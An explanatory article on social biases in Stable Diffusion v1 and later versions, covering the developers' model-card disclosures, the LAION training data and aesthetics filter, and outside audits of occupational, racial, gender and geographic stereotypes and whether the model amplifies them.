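# Social biases in Stable Diffusion: what the developers disclosed, what outside studies found, and attempts at a remedy

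## The model and the biases its developers disclosed

Stable Diffusion is a text-to-image model that generates a picture from a written description, called a prompt. Its first public family, Stable Diffusion v1, came out in August 2022. A prompt seldom specifies everything about the people in a picture, so the model fills in details such as skin color, sex, age, clothes and surroundings. Social bias in such a model is a consistent slant in how it fills in those details, or in the traits it gives to a group that the prompt names. The developers of v1 warned of some of this bias in the model card, a document that describes a model's training data, intended uses, limits and known risks. Outside researchers and journalists have since measured much more.

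Robin Rombach, of the Machine Vision and Learning group at LMU Munich, and Patrick Esser, of the company Runway, led the project. The group released the model under the name CompVis, which it had used at Heidelberg. Staff at the start-up Stability AI and the open research communities EleutherAI and LAION helped, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*. The training ran on Stability AI's servers, according to LMU Munich's *Revolutionizing image generation by AI* (2022). More than 10,000 beta testers were already making 1.7 million images a day when researchers got access to the weights, the numbers that make up the model and are set during training. The public release followed within weeks and comprised four checkpoints, v1-1 to v1-4, which are copies of the network from different points in its training; v1-5 came later.

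### From prompt to picture

Stable Diffusion's design comes from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). The model consists of a text encoder, a denoising network and a decoder.

Stable Diffusion v1 uses the text encoder from CLIP to turn the prompt into a series of vectors. CLIP is an OpenAI model that places images and texts in one numerical space, so that a picture and a fitting caption lie close together. Stable Diffusion's developers used the pretrained encoder and kept it frozen during training, so any associations it had already learned stayed unchanged. OpenAI's researchers wrote in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) that training on unfiltered image-text pairs from the internet had left CLIP with many social biases. *Evaluating CLIP* (Agarwal, Krueger and colleagues, 2021)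 found in preliminary probes that the model can inherit biases known from earlier computer-vision systems. If the vector for "nurse" lies closer to pictures of women than to pictures of men, for example, the encoded prompt is already skewed toward women before image generation begins.

The denoising network starts from random noise on a grid much smaller than the final picture. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the grid has 64 by 64 cells. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the grid, and the program subtracts part of that estimate. After about fifty steps, the noise has become a compressed picture. A mechanism called cross-attention feeds the prompt's vectors into each estimate, so the words influence the picture.

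During training the developers took a compressed image, added noise ε to it and adjusted the network to make its guess ε̂ as close as possible to the true noise. The quantity to minimise was the average of

‖ε − ε̂(zₜ, t, y)‖²

where zₜ is the noisy image, t the noise level and y the caption. The average runs over the training pairs, so common pairings count for more than rare ones. If most images with "nurse" in the caption show women, guesses that lead towards a woman pay off most often, and a prompt that leaves gender open will usually end there.

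A further setting, guidance, can sharpen the effect. At every step the program makes one estimate with the prompt and one without, and then overshoots in the direction of the prompt:

ε̂ = ε̂(no prompt) + s · [ε̂(prompt) − ε̂(no prompt)]

The guidance scale, s, is usually set to 7.5 for v1. Guidance makes pictures match their prompts better but somewhat reduces their variety. When Rombach and colleagues applied a mild guidance of 1.5 to an earlier model, precision (roughly, how realistic the outputs are) rose from 0.71 to 0.87, while recall (how much of the variety of real images they cover) fell from 0.62 to 0.48. That test used the object categories of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and did not measure gender or race. Still, because guidance favors typical images over varied ones, it could plausibly make a group that is a majority in the data appear in nearly all the pictures.

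The decoder then expands the small grid into a full image in one pass. This step can degrade fine detail, including in faces. The decoder has less opportunity than the other two parts to add a social bias, because the grid already largely determines who is in the picture and where they are.

### The data and the taste filter

The training images came from LAION-2B(en), a set of some 2.3 billion web images with English captions. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and collected images that had alt-text. Alt-text is the description a page provides in case the image cannot load or the reader cannot see it. Software sorted these texts by language, and a small CLIP model then scored how well each text matched its image. The team discarded English pairs that scored below 0.28. Across all languages, filtering by score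 removed about 90% of some 50 billion images.

Stable Diffusion v1 used CLIP to process prompts, and a smaller version of CLIP had scored captions to determine which were good enough for training. Schuhmann and colleagues conceded that the scoring might exacerbate CLIP's biases, and cited earlier work in which a malicious caption scored higher than a benign one. They could not easily assess this effect because OpenAI had not published CLIP's training data. They recommended their dataset for academic research only.

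Later counts give some idea of what remained in the training data. In *Where Do Images Come From?*, Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find place names in captions about 20 everyday things, such as houses and flags, across three large datasets, one of them a re-release of LAION's English set. Of the captions in which it found a place name, 48.0% referred to the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada, 3.8% to Africa and 1.8% to South America. The closest evidence on the people in the images concerns LAION-400M, a smaller dataset related to the v1 data. In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) ran classifiers over almost 200 million detected figures and labelled 42% as men and 35% as women. They labelled about 28% as White, roughly four times the share labelled Black, the next largest group. More than half the figures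 got no racial label, so White figures were a majority of those that did.

From v1-2 onwards, the developers filtered the training images for beauty, keeping only those that another program, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, scored above 5.0. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) found that the ratings used to train the predictor came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. In their audit, images whose captions mention women were more likely to pass a stricter threshold of 6.5, while those whose captions mention men or LGBTQ+ people were more likely to fail it.

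That threshold is higher than the 5.0 used for v1, but the same audit gives some indication of the effect of a 5.0 cutoff. Among images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, the median score was 5.73 for European paintings, 4.56 for Islamic art and 4.71 for the arts of Africa, the ancient Americas and Oceania. A cutoff of 5.0 would therefore keep the typical European painting and drop the typical Islamic piece. Part of the gap may arise because the filter scores flat, figurative pictures higher than photographs of objects, since Greek and Roman art had an even lower median, 4.29. In v1's pictures of people, Girrbach and colleagues found gender skews that tracked the data about equally well in v1-1, which predates the filter, and in v1-4, which suggests that the filter was not the main source of those skews.

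### Default, stereotype and amplification

Audits of v1 measure several different things under the one word "bias". The prompt "a photo of a nurse" is enough to separate them.

A default is what the model draws when the prompt leaves an attribute open. The nurse prompt gives no race or country, so if nearly every picture shows a white person in an American-looking ward, whiteness and an American setting are defaults. These defaults may have nothing to do with nursing, since "a photo of a baker" might also produce white faces.

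A stereotype is a link in the outputs between a social group and a role, trait or condition. If the nurse prompt yields women and "a photo of a surgeon" yields men, the model links women to nursing in particular. An observer has to compare prompts to see this, because with the nurse prompt alone they could not rule out that the model draws women for every job.

A model amplifies a bias when its outputs are skewed in the same direction as a named outside benchmark, but more strongly. Suppose that 98 of 100 generated nurses look like women, while women hold 88 of 100 nursing jobs (both figures are invented). Measured against the workforce, the model amplifies the skew by ten percentage points. If 98 of 100 nurses in the training images were also women, the model copies the skew in those images without amplifying it. If only 80 of the generated nurses looked like women, the outputs would still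 fit the stereotype, but they would not amplify the workforce's skew. Generated figures have no gender or race of their own, so these counts depend on what a viewer or classifier perceives.

### What the model card discloses

In CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, Rombach and Esser discuss bias in a single paragraph under the heading "Limitations and Bias". They first caution that image generators can "reinforce or exacerbate social biases", then make four more specific claims.

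The developers disclosed that the training images come mainly with English descriptions. This was a choice, since LAION had also gathered 2.26 billion pairs in more than 100 other languages. The developers infer that communities and cultures using other languages are "likely to be insufficiently accounted for". They gave no count, but later evidence supports this. Basu and colleagues found that South America accounts for 26.4% of the countries mentioned in LAION's Spanish captions, against 1.8% in English ones.

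The developers' best-known claim is that "white and western cultures are often set as the default". They did not say how often, and outsiders had to test the claim. Language explains only part of this default, because an English caption can accompany a picture of anyone and many English speakers are neither white nor Western. The makeup of the English-language web must matter too. The developers' last claim is that prompts in other languages give significantly worse results, but they gave no figure and named no languages.

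In the terms above, CompVis disclosed a default. The word "exacerbate" suggests amplification, but no benchmark supports it, and the paragraph on bias doesn't mention any occupation, gender or particular stereotype. The developers evaluated the checkpoints on 10,000 prompts for the card, but only to compare them at different guidance settings. They had already raised the issue of bias in 2021, when Rombach and colleagues wrote that deep learning tends to reproduce or exacerbate biases in its data, and that how far their own method misrepresents the data was still an important research question.

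According to a note at its foot, the Stable Diffusion card is based on the card for DALL·E Mini, an open-source attempt to reproduce OpenAI's image generator DALL·E. The DALL·E Mini card has almost the same sentence, with white and Western culture "asserted as a default". It also reports that initial tests found disturbing stereotypes across social and occupational groups, too few people of colour, and images that put white people in positions of privilege. It recommends telling users about the biases and curating more diverse training data. Ten people wrote the card, and only one of them, Boris Dayma, is on its list of the model's developers.

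Rombach and Esser copied the section on misuse from this template, and acknowledged doing so, but left out the findings and recommendations on bias. The findings concerned a different model with different training data, which is a fair reason not to copy them. However, Rombach and Esser did not replace them with tests of Stable Diffusion, and a reader of the Stable Diffusion card would not learn that a comparable system had produced stereotypes.

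The paragraph on bias was already in the first version of the card, which accompanied the research release. Stability AI's card for version 2.1, on Microsoft's *stabilityai-stable-diffusion-2-1* page, repeats it almost word for word and adds a sentence stating that version 2 "mirrors and exacerbates biases" so strongly that viewers need a warning whatever the prompt. The version 1 card had said only that the model "can" do this, and neither card gives a measurement.

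### Research only, under an open licence

The terms of use changed more than the model card did. The research release came with a short licence that allowed research use only (Rombach, 2022, *stable diffusion*). The licence also barred users from distributing any content on the card's list of misuses, which includes the intentional promotion of "harmful stereotypes".

For the public release, *Release under CreativeML Open RAIL M License* (Esser, 2022) replaced these terms with a licence dated 22 August 2022. It permits commercial use, subject to eleven restrictions. Two prohibit uses that discriminate against people, in intention or in effect, and another prohibits disparaging or harassing others. The licence does not contain the word "stereotype". Its preamble describes it as "informed by the model card", but the card's list of misuses is no longer part of the binding terms.

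The card still describes the model as "intended for research purposes only" and asks users not to create content that spreads stereotypes. A company could therefore sell the model's pictures without breaking the licence, though this would go against the card. Esser's release notes allow commercial use but recommend against building products on the weights without further safeguards, partly because of their known biases. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* made ethical and legal use the user's responsibility. The old licence and the card both address people who spread stereotypes on purpose, not someone who types "a photo of a nurse" and gets a stereotyped picture without intending to.

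The open release did let outsiders check the model for bias. With the weights on their own machines, auditors can pick a checkpoint, fix the random seed and guidance setting, generate as many images as they can pay for, and let others repeat the run on the identical network. Girrbach and colleagues generated 742,000 images with v1-1 and v1-4. Auditors cannot be sure of the same control over a model behind a web interface, because its owner can change the network or rewrite prompts without notice. LAION's captions and image links were also public, so researchers could look for the source of a skew as well as measure its size. They could not search CLIP's training data, which OpenAI kept closed. Researchers have less to work with for later versions. Taylor and colleagues point out that Stability AI's 2024 model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large describes the training data only as a wide variety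 of synthetic and filtered public material.

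## Stereotypes found in the generated images

The developers warned of a white and Western default in the model card but named no stereotype. About three months after the public release, *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) reported stereotypes in v1-4's images of people, jobs and household objects. The researchers presented the paper in June 2023 at FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing. Bloomberg published an analysis of gender and skin tone in several thousand Stable Diffusion images the same month.

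### Ten descriptions of a person

Bianchi and colleagues prompted v1-4 with "A photo of the face of [descriptor]", using ten descriptors that mention no race, gender or nationality, and generated 100 images for each. "An attractive person" produced faces with pale skin, blue eyes or long, straight hair. "An emotional person" and "a seductive person" produced women who looked white, and "a person cleaning" produced only feminine faces. "A poor person", "a thug" and "a person stealing" produced faces with dark skin and features stereotypically associated with Black people. "A terrorist" gave brown faces with dark hair and beards, "an illegal person" gave brown faces, and "an exotic person" gave darker skin and non-European adornment. Two further prompts, "a happy couple" and "a happy family", produced couples who appeared to be a man and a woman.

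These count as stereotypes here because the faces change with the descriptor. The evidence is mostly visual. The researchers published a random sample of ten pictures per descriptor and described what they saw, but for most descriptors they did not count how many of the 100 pictures fitted the description. They also acknowledged that some prompts have no harmless answer, since nobody can draw "the face of a poor person" without assuming that poverty shows in a face.

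They deliberately chose striking cases. They argued that these models were still poorly understood and that qualitative work suits a subject that lacks a theory. They also cited research suggesting that vivid examples of a harm often motivate people to act more than rates do, and they wanted to offset the attractive pictures that websites select to promote image generators. Striking cases are a reasonable way to show that ordinary wording can trigger a stereotype, but they give little idea of how often this happens across the prompts people actually type, because most of the ten descriptors are already loaded.

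Pairs of opposite prompts can give a fairer test than single prompts. *A Friendly Face* (2023) used pairs such as "powerless" and "powerful" or "threatening" and "benevolent" on Stable Diffusion, Midjourney and DALL·E 2. Ghosh and Caliskan (2023) report in *'Person' == Light-skinned, Western Man, and Sexualization of Women of Color* that the trends in that study differed between the three systems, so a stereotype found in one generator may be absent from another.

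Small changes in a prompt's wording can also affect the images. Teo, Abdollahzadeh and Cheung (2023), in *On Measuring Fairness in Generative Models*, asked Stable Diffusion for the face of "a person", "one person", "an individual" and "a human being", and found that the balance of men and women differed markedly between these near-synonyms. Bianchi and colleagues, however, got similar results when they tried other templates, such as "a photo of a person working as X".

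### Occupations and the CLIP labels

Bianchi and colleagues used CLIP's image encoder to assign a gender and a race to every face generated for an occupation, so that they could compare their results with US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures.

They began with portraits from the Chicago Face Dataset, whose subjects had stated their own gender and race. For gender they took 75 photographs of men and 75 of women, with 25 from each of three racial groups. For race they sampled 100 photographs of people who identified as Asian, Black or white. CLIP turned each photograph into a vector v, and the researchers averaged the vectors of each group g:

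m(g) = (v₁ + v₂ + … + vₙ) / n

They then compared the vector x of each generated face with every group average, using the cosine of the angle between the two:

cos(x, m(g)) = x · m(g) / (‖x‖ ‖m(g)‖)

Each face was labeled with one of two genders and one of three races, in each case the group with the highest cosine similarity. The published results combine the races into white and non-white.

By this method, 99% of the software developer images showed white people, while the paper puts the white share of US software developers at 56%. The main text includes software developers, but the appendix's list of ten occupations does not. Every image of a nurse, housekeeper or flight attendant showed a woman. The images of software developers and chefs were far more male than the workforce in those jobs. About one in five US software developers are women, according to Science News Explores' *AI image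 generators tend to exaggerate stereotypes*.

Cooks and chefs both prepare food, but chefs have more prestige and earn nearly twice as much in the United States. A larger share of cooks than of chefs identify as white, yet most cooks in the generated images were non-white and most chefs were white. A model that exaggerated the workforce's racial skew would have kept the real order, so the researchers concluded that the images reflect ideas about prestige and whiteness. This complicates the model card's warning, because whiteness cannot be a uniform default if neither prompt mentions race and only the one for chefs produced mostly white faces.

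The labeling procedure has no category for Latino, Middle Eastern or mixed-race faces, or for faces that CLIP cannot classify. It also gives each face the label of the closest average, however small the margin. "99% white" therefore means that 99 of 100 faces were closer to the white average than to the Black or Asian one, and some of them may have been ambiguous to a human viewer.

CLIP also makes mistakes. Teo and colleagues had people label about 2,000 Stable Diffusion faces by hand and compared the results with CLIP's. CLIP's estimates of the gender shares were off by between 1.49% and 9.14% of the true value, depending on the prompt. If p is the true share of women, and CLIP recognizes women with accuracy a and men with accuracy b, the share it reports will on average be

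p̂ = p · a + (1 − p) · (1 − b)

If labelling were 95% accurate for both women and men, about 95% of a set of images showing only women would be labelled female. Random errors like these pull extreme results towards the middle, so they cannot explain why every nurse was labelled female.

The labels could be systematically wrong, because CLIP's vector describes the whole picture, including a uniform or a headset. If CLIP associates nursing with women, a nurse's tunic could move the vector for a picture of a man towards the female average. Bianchi and colleagues justified using CLIP by calling it the core representational component of Stable Diffusion, and described the labels as the way the model itself represents the images. That goes too far, because Stable Diffusion v1 reads prompts with CLIP's text half, while the labels come from the image half, which plays no part in drawing the picture.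 There is still reason for caution, since the two halves were trained together and the same association could skew both the picture and its label.

The published samples lend some support to the CLIP-based results, because the developers look pale and masculine and the housekeepers look feminine. Bloomberg's reporters, who labelled gender by eye rather than with CLIP, also found a higher share of women among the generated housekeepers than among housekeepers in the US workforce.

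### Kitchens, front doors and the Western default

Bianchi and colleagues also tested which continent v1-4 defaults to when it depicts household objects. They prompted it for "a photo of [object]" and for the same object in North America, Asia and Africa. They averaged the CLIP vectors of the images for each continent, then found which average was nearest to each image from the prompt that named no continent. The North American average was nearest for 100% of the backyard images, 99% of the front doors, 99% of the armchairs and 96% of the kitchens.

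Europe was not among the options, so a kitchen that would look ordinary in Germany could still count as North American. *Demographic Stereotypes in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), a later policy brief by the same researchers, nevertheless restates the result as a finding that the objects "are North American in style". The wording of the prompts may also have contributed. Americans seldom caption a photograph of their own kitchen "in North America", so the phrase may have changed the images very little, whereas "in Africa" added signs of poverty. Images from the general prompt would then resemble the North American ones partly because the two prompts had almost the same effect.

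Human judgments provide a better test. Basu, Babu and Pruthi (2023), in *Inspecting the Geographical Representativeness of Images from Text-to-Image Models*, asked 540 people in 27 countries how well generated pictures of ten things, among them houses, roads and weddings, matched their own surroundings. The scale ran from 1 to 5. When the prompt named no country, Stable Diffusion scored as follows (the study does not name the version):

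| Raters' country | Average score |
|---|---|
| United States | 3.46 |
| India | 3.03 |
| Canada | 2.91 |
| United Kingdom | 2.88 |
| South Africa | 2.78 |
| Germany | 2.49 |
| Finland | 2.10 |
| Greece | 1.97 |
| Japan | 1.94 |
| Average of all 27 | 2.44 |

The American score supports the idea of an American default, but there is less support for a broader Western one, since Greeks and Finns recognized their surroundings less often than Indians and South Africans did. Across both generators in the study, Stable Diffusion and DALL·E 2, scores rose with a country's population (a correlation of 0.64) but did not correlate with its wealth per head. However, South Africa was the only African country with enough respondents, and people who take paid online surveys may live in more Americanized surroundings than their neighbors.

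Basu, Babu and Pruthi also checked whether CLIP could replace their raters. Given two pictures, CLIP picked the one people found more representative 52.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They then predicted each picture's rating from the most similar picture that people had already rated. When they used CLIP's vectors to measure similarity, the errors were larger than if they had predicted "3" every time. Telling a Brazilian house from an Italian one is harder than telling North America from Africa, so the household-object result may still hold. Still, CLIP's percentages are weaker evidence of an American default than the human ratings.

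The most direct test of what kind of person Stable Diffusion depicts by default used a later version, v2.1. Ghosh and Caliskan generated 50 images for each of 136 prompts and compared "a front-facing photo of a person" with versions that named a gender, a country or a continent. For each two prompts compared, they averaged the CLIP similarity of all 2,500 possible image pairs. "A person" was most similar to a person from Europe (0.71) and North America (0.68), and much less similar to one from Africa (0.43) or Asia (0.41). Among countries, the United States scored highest (0.77) and Papua New Guinea lowest (0.31). The gender gap was far smaller, with 0.64 for a man and 0.59 for a woman, so the evidence for "man" in the paper's title is weaker than for "light-skinned" and "Western".

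Ghosh and Caliskan used CLIP to score how similar pictures were, so bias in CLIP could make the pictures look more slanted than they are. They anticipated this objection and replied that Stable Diffusion itself uses CLIP, so any such bias is also the generator's, but this does not rule out exaggerated scores. More convincingly, they also compared pictures by eye on a five-step scale of similarity, and the results agreed closely with CLIP's scores.

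One audit, *Bias in Generative AI* (2024), did not find mostly white faces. It classified more than half of the people in Stable Diffusion's occupational portraits as Asian and only 5% as Black. The shortage of Black faces is compatible with the other studies. Differences in model version, prompts or classifier might explain why this audit found so many Asian faces when 99% of generated developers were white in earlier results. A white default therefore looks well supported for some versions and prompts, but auditors cannot assume it for others.

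### Prompts that name a group

Bianchi and colleagues gave v1-4 prompts that named a nationality but not the person's circumstances. In their examples, "a photo of an American man with his car" produced a shiny new car, while the same prompt for Ethiopian and Iraqi men produced battered ones. Prompts about a man and his house followed the same pattern. "An Ethiopian man" often produced men who looked malnourished, and "an Iraqi man" could produce images of soldiers and war. The paper shows two random images per prompt and does not report how often these stereotypes appeared.

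Ghosh and Caliskan measured a different stereotype, the sexualization of women from some countries, by running v2.1's pictures of women through software that detects sexual content. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for "sexy" was 0.77 for women from Venezuela and 0.73 for women from Colombia, compared with 0.32 for the United States and 0.16 for the United Kingdom. Stable Diffusion's safety filter had already blacked out 17 of the 150 pictures for Colombia, Venezuela and Peru. They defended the detector by citing earlier work in which it missed sexual images that people had flagged. That suggests the scores are too low overall, but does not show that the detector treats all nationalities alike. Ghosh and Caliskan also inspected the pictures themselves and found that those of American and European women were mostly headshots, while those of Latin American, Indian and Egyptian women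 emphasized the body.

To test whether users could avoid such results by rewording their prompts, Bianchi and colleagues first added "from diverse cultures", a phrase that earlier research had found helpful. It produced more varied software developers and flight attendants, but the darker skin and Middle Eastern features remained in 100 new images each of "an exotic person" and "a terrorist". The researchers suspect that the model treats "diverse" as meaning different from a white American norm, in which case the phrase would reinforce these two stereotypes.

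The researchers then wrote prompts that contradicted the stereotypes. For "a white poor person", most faces still had darker skin, and some differed only in having blue eyes. Images for "a white terrorist" often showed someone with a long beard. "An African man and his fancy house" and "an African man and his mansion" both produced a simple hut or a broken-down building. For "a wealthy African man and his house", the man wore a suit, but the house was no better. A Google image search for an African man and his mansion found a suitable photograph, so such pictures existed on the web.

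The researchers inferred from these cases that the model is "fundamentally unable" to separate poverty from Blackness, whatever the prompt. Their evidence covers a handful of phrases and one checkpoint at its default settings. Another explanation is that v1-4 may do poorly with any unusual combination of attributes. A reversed prompt such as "an American man and his mud hut" would help distinguish the two explanations. If the model drew the hut correctly, the failure with the mansion would have to come from the association with Africa. Under either explanation, a user who noticed the stereotype and tried to correct it in plain words often could not.

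### Bloomberg's analysis of skin tone and gender

Bloomberg's reporters Leonardo Nicoletti and Dina Bass used larger samples, generating 300 images for each of 17 prompts, or 5,100 in total. Fourteen prompts asked Stable Diffusion for faces of people in different jobs, seven that the reporters classed as high-paying and seven as low-paying. The other three used the crime-related terms "inmate", "drug dealer" and "terrorist". *Stable Biases*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the method but does not name the model version.

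The reporters labelled each person by eye as a man, a woman or ambiguous. Women made up 3% of the generated judges, compared with 34% of US judges, and 7% of the generated doctors, compared with 39% of US doctors. Only one of the 300 generated engineers was a woman, although women are 14% of US engineers. Women were overrepresented relative to the workforce in only four jobs, all from the low-paying group: cashier, dishwasher, housekeeper and social worker. Bass told Marketplace's *Is AI more biased than humans?* (2023) that US figures were "not a perfect comparison" for a model trained on images from around the world.

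The reporters measured skin tone by averaging the color of all the skin pixels in a picture and placing the result on the six-type Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists use. They counted the first three types as lighter and the last three as darker. Lighter skin was more common in pictures of high-paying jobs, and darker skin was more common in pictures of low-paying ones such as fast-food worker. More than 80% of the pictured inmates and more than half of the pictured drug dealers had darker skin. Pictures of terrorists often showed beards and head coverings.

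This procedure avoids CLIP and doesn't require the reporters to guess anyone's race, but an average of pixels depends on the light in the scene as well as on the skin. If the model tends to place inmates in dim cells and doctors in bright clinics, the inmates will measure darker even when their complexions are the same. Lighting could therefore widen the measured gap between jobs, but it is less likely to account for all of it, especially where the faces also differ in other features.

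The Fitzpatrick scale is also coarse. *DrawL* (2024) notes that it separates darker skin tones poorly, and uses the ten-step Monk scale instead. The study found that Stable Diffusion produced darker-skinned figures for prompts in African American English than for prompts in standard English, so dialect alone can trigger a racial association. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) records lightness and hue as separate numbers instead of sorting skin into types, though lighting can still affect both.

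Skin tone is a poor substitute for race, because people who identify with the same race have a wide range of complexions. The BLS records workers' race, not their skin tone. According to *Stable Biases*, Bloomberg's reporters warned that skin color does not equate to race, which makes a comparison with workforce data invalid. The comparison is invalid even for a job where the two percentages match. The skin figures can show that the model draws inmates with darker skin than judges, but not that it exaggerates a real difference. *Fair in Mind, Fair in Action?* (2026) still makes the substitution, listing 78.6% of judges and 60.1% of carpenters in a table under the heading "Light Skin (Proxy)".

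*Who Defines Fairness?* (2026) found much the same pattern as Bloomberg across a larger set of 30 occupations, using Realistic Vision v5.1, a variant of Stable Diffusion. Skin tone varied systematically with the status of the job. Of the images for high-status jobs, 69% showed the second-lightest Fitzpatrick skin type and less than 2% showed either of the two darkest. Bloomberg's choice of 14 jobs is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, although lighting could still contribute to it.

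## Whether the model exaggerates existing inequalities

Auditors have tested whether Stable Diffusion amplifies existing skews by comparing its pictures with the US workforce, with its training images and with an even split between women and men. The results differ by benchmark, which explains much of the disagreement about amplification.

A simple measure makes the comparison explicit. If G is the percentage of women in the generated images for a job, and B the percentage in the benchmark, then the amplification is

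A = |G − 50| − |B − 50|

A positive result means that the generated images are further from an even split than the benchmark is. The formula only makes sense when both are skewed in the same direction. Suppose women hold 60% of the jobs in an occupation but appear in 20% of its generated images. Then A is 20 points, even though the model has reversed the workforce's skew rather than exaggerated it.

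*The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) uses this measure and illustrates the problem with an example in which 10% of the generated engineers are women. The table compares that figure with the paper's two training-data benchmarks, the workforce figure that Bloomberg used, and an even split.

| Benchmark | Women among engineers | Amplification (points) |
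|---|---|---|
| Even split | 50% | 40 |
| Training images with "engineer" in the caption | 25% | 15 |
| US workforce | 14% | 4 |
| The same training images, minus those whose captions indicate gender | 10% | 0 |

Each row compares the same pictures with a different baseline. The even split tests whether the output is skewed at all. The workforce figure tests whether the pictures misrepresent who does the job in the United States, and the training images test whether the model added any skew beyond what was already in them.

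None of these is automatically the fair standard. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, use BLS figures but point out that a model could match them and still be unfair, because the workforce is unequal. A match would show only that the model doesn't exaggerate that inequality.

### Comparing pictures with pictures

The broadest comparison with the workforce is in *Stable Bias*, which Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. The paper tested Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v2 and OpenAI's DALL·E 2 on 146 occupations from the BLS list.

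They declined to assign a gender or ethnicity to any generated figure. An invented person has neither, and they argue that real people identify their own, which nobody can determine from a face. Using a fixed list of labels would also build the assumptions behind it into every result. They therefore measured how often visual features that viewers might associate with gender or ethnicity appeared.

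The researchers first made a reference set of images. They combined four gender wordings ("man", "woman", "non-binary person" and the unspecified "person") with 17 options for ethnicity to make 68 prompts of the form "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work". Each of the three systems generated ten images per prompt, for a total of 2,040. A question-answering model called BLIP turned each image into a vector while processing a question about the person's appearance, which kept the vector focused on the person rather than the background. The researchers then grouped the vectors into 24 clusters of similar images.

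Next they generated 210 images per occupation with each system and assigned each image to one of the clusters. The clusters have no labels, but the prompts used to generate their reference images suggest what each contains. The largest cluster contained 40.1% of the occupational images. Its reference images came mainly from prompts for a man or an unspecified person, most often described as "Caucasian" or "White" or with no ethnicity given.

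In a separate test, one program wrote a caption for each occupational image, and BLIP answered the question "What word best describes this person's appearance?" Of the captions that gave a gender, 38.0% described women for v1.4, 33.5% for v2 and 20.0% for DALL·E 2, while women's average share across the occupations was 47.0% in BLS data. BLIP's answers gave similar shares (37.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%), but fewer than half of them contained a gendered word, so the results for single jobs can be badly wrong. In the 2023 preprint of *Stable Bias*, women make up 100% of the police officers v1.4 drew according to BLIP's answers, but 10% according to the captions.

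### A shift towards men

To compare the clusters with the workforce, Luccioni and colleagues ranked the occupations by their share of women in the BLS figures and divided them into five groups of 29 or 30. They then counted how many images fell into clusters where "woman" was one of the two most common gender wordings.

| Fifth of occupations | Women in the workforce (%) | v1.4, "woman" clusters (%) | v2 (%) | DALL·E 2 (%) |
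|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest women | 7.5 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 1.4 |
| Second | 26.5 | 15.2 | 14.9 | 2.8 |
| Middle | 47.1 | 32.2 | 23.1 | 6.0 |
| Fourth | 68.4 | 54.3 | 46.3 | 21.6 |
| Most women | 86.8 | 83.0 | 78.3 | 56.3 |

Stable Diffusion v1.4 does not exaggerate the workforce's skews in both directions, because it underrepresents women even in female-dominated jobs. Women's share of v1.4's output is 14.1 points below their share of the workforce where they hold 68.4% of the jobs, and 3.8 points below where they hold 86.8%. It is also lower by 11.3 points in the second most male-dominated fifth of jobs and by 14.9 points in the middle fifth. It is higher only in the most male-dominated fifth, by 1.0 point.

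The amplification measure gives −1.0, +11.3, +14.9, −14.1 and −3.8 points for the five rows, an average of only about 1.5, while the average share of women falls from 47.3% to 38.6%. A shift towards men therefore describes v1.4's averages better than a general exaggeration. The shift enlarges the existing skew in the mostly male and balanced jobs and reduces it in the mostly female ones. It is larger in v2 and much larger in DALL·E 2, where women's clusters account for only 6.0% of the images even for jobs that men and women share almost equally.

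The share of images in "woman" clusters is only a proxy for the share of women. Several of those clusters also contain many reference images from "non-binary person" prompts, and each image is assigned to the cluster it resembles most, even if it resembles none of them closely. The researchers give margins of error of about half a point, but these cover only random variation in generating images, not mistakes in assigning them. The captions give v1.4 an average of 38.0%, close to the clusters' 38.6%, which is some reassurance. But the two methods are not fully independent, because the caption program and BLIP were both trained on MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs.

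For race, by contrast, the same comparison suggests that v1.4 reduces the differences between jobs instead of exaggerating them, though it still shows somewhat fewer Black people overall than the workforce has. In the fifth of occupations with the fewest Black workers, 4.7% of the workforce is Black, and 6.6% of v1.4's images fall into clusters associated with the word "Black". In the fifth with the most, the figures are 22.1% and 16.8%. The figures for v1.4 may be too high, because "Southeast Asian" is the most common ethnicity wording in one of the clusters counted as "Black". For DALL·E 2, the share stays between 3.4% and 5.3% whatever the job.

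### Why other studies found totals of 100%

Bianchi and colleagues reported that v1.4 drew only women as nurses, housekeepers and flight attendants. Compared job by job, their results mostly agree with those of the *Stable Bias* preprint, despite the apparent conflict with a shift towards men. In the preprint's caption results, 99.5% of v1.4's nurses and 1.9% of its software developers were women. Both studies found near-total skews in these two jobs.

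Whether a study finds exaggeration depends heavily on which jobs it examines. According to the preprint, women are 86.7% of US nurses and 84.7% of US clerks, but in the captions for v1.4 they made up 99.5% of the nurses and only 53.4% of the clerks. An audit of nurses alone would report 12.8 points of amplification, while an audit of clerks alone would report that the model had nearly balanced a female-dominated job. For accountants, the majority reverses, from 62.0% women in the workforce to 18.8% in the captions. Averages over 29 or 30 jobs conceal these differences, and a list of about ten jobs, several chosen for their imbalance, can hide the shift towards men.

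The prompts differed too. Bianchi and colleagues asked for "a photo of the face of" a worker, without further description. In the preprint, Luccioni and colleagues made 210 images per job, using the job title alone and with each of 20 adjectives, such as "compassionate" and "stubborn". The final paper describes prompts that name only the job, but it reports the same number of images per job and the same average caption results, so most of its images probably came from prompts with adjectives too. For v1.4, the share of images in clusters dominated by "man" prompts varied widely with the adjective, from 36% with "compassionate" to 73% with "unreasonable", so mixing such prompts makes a total of 100% less likely.

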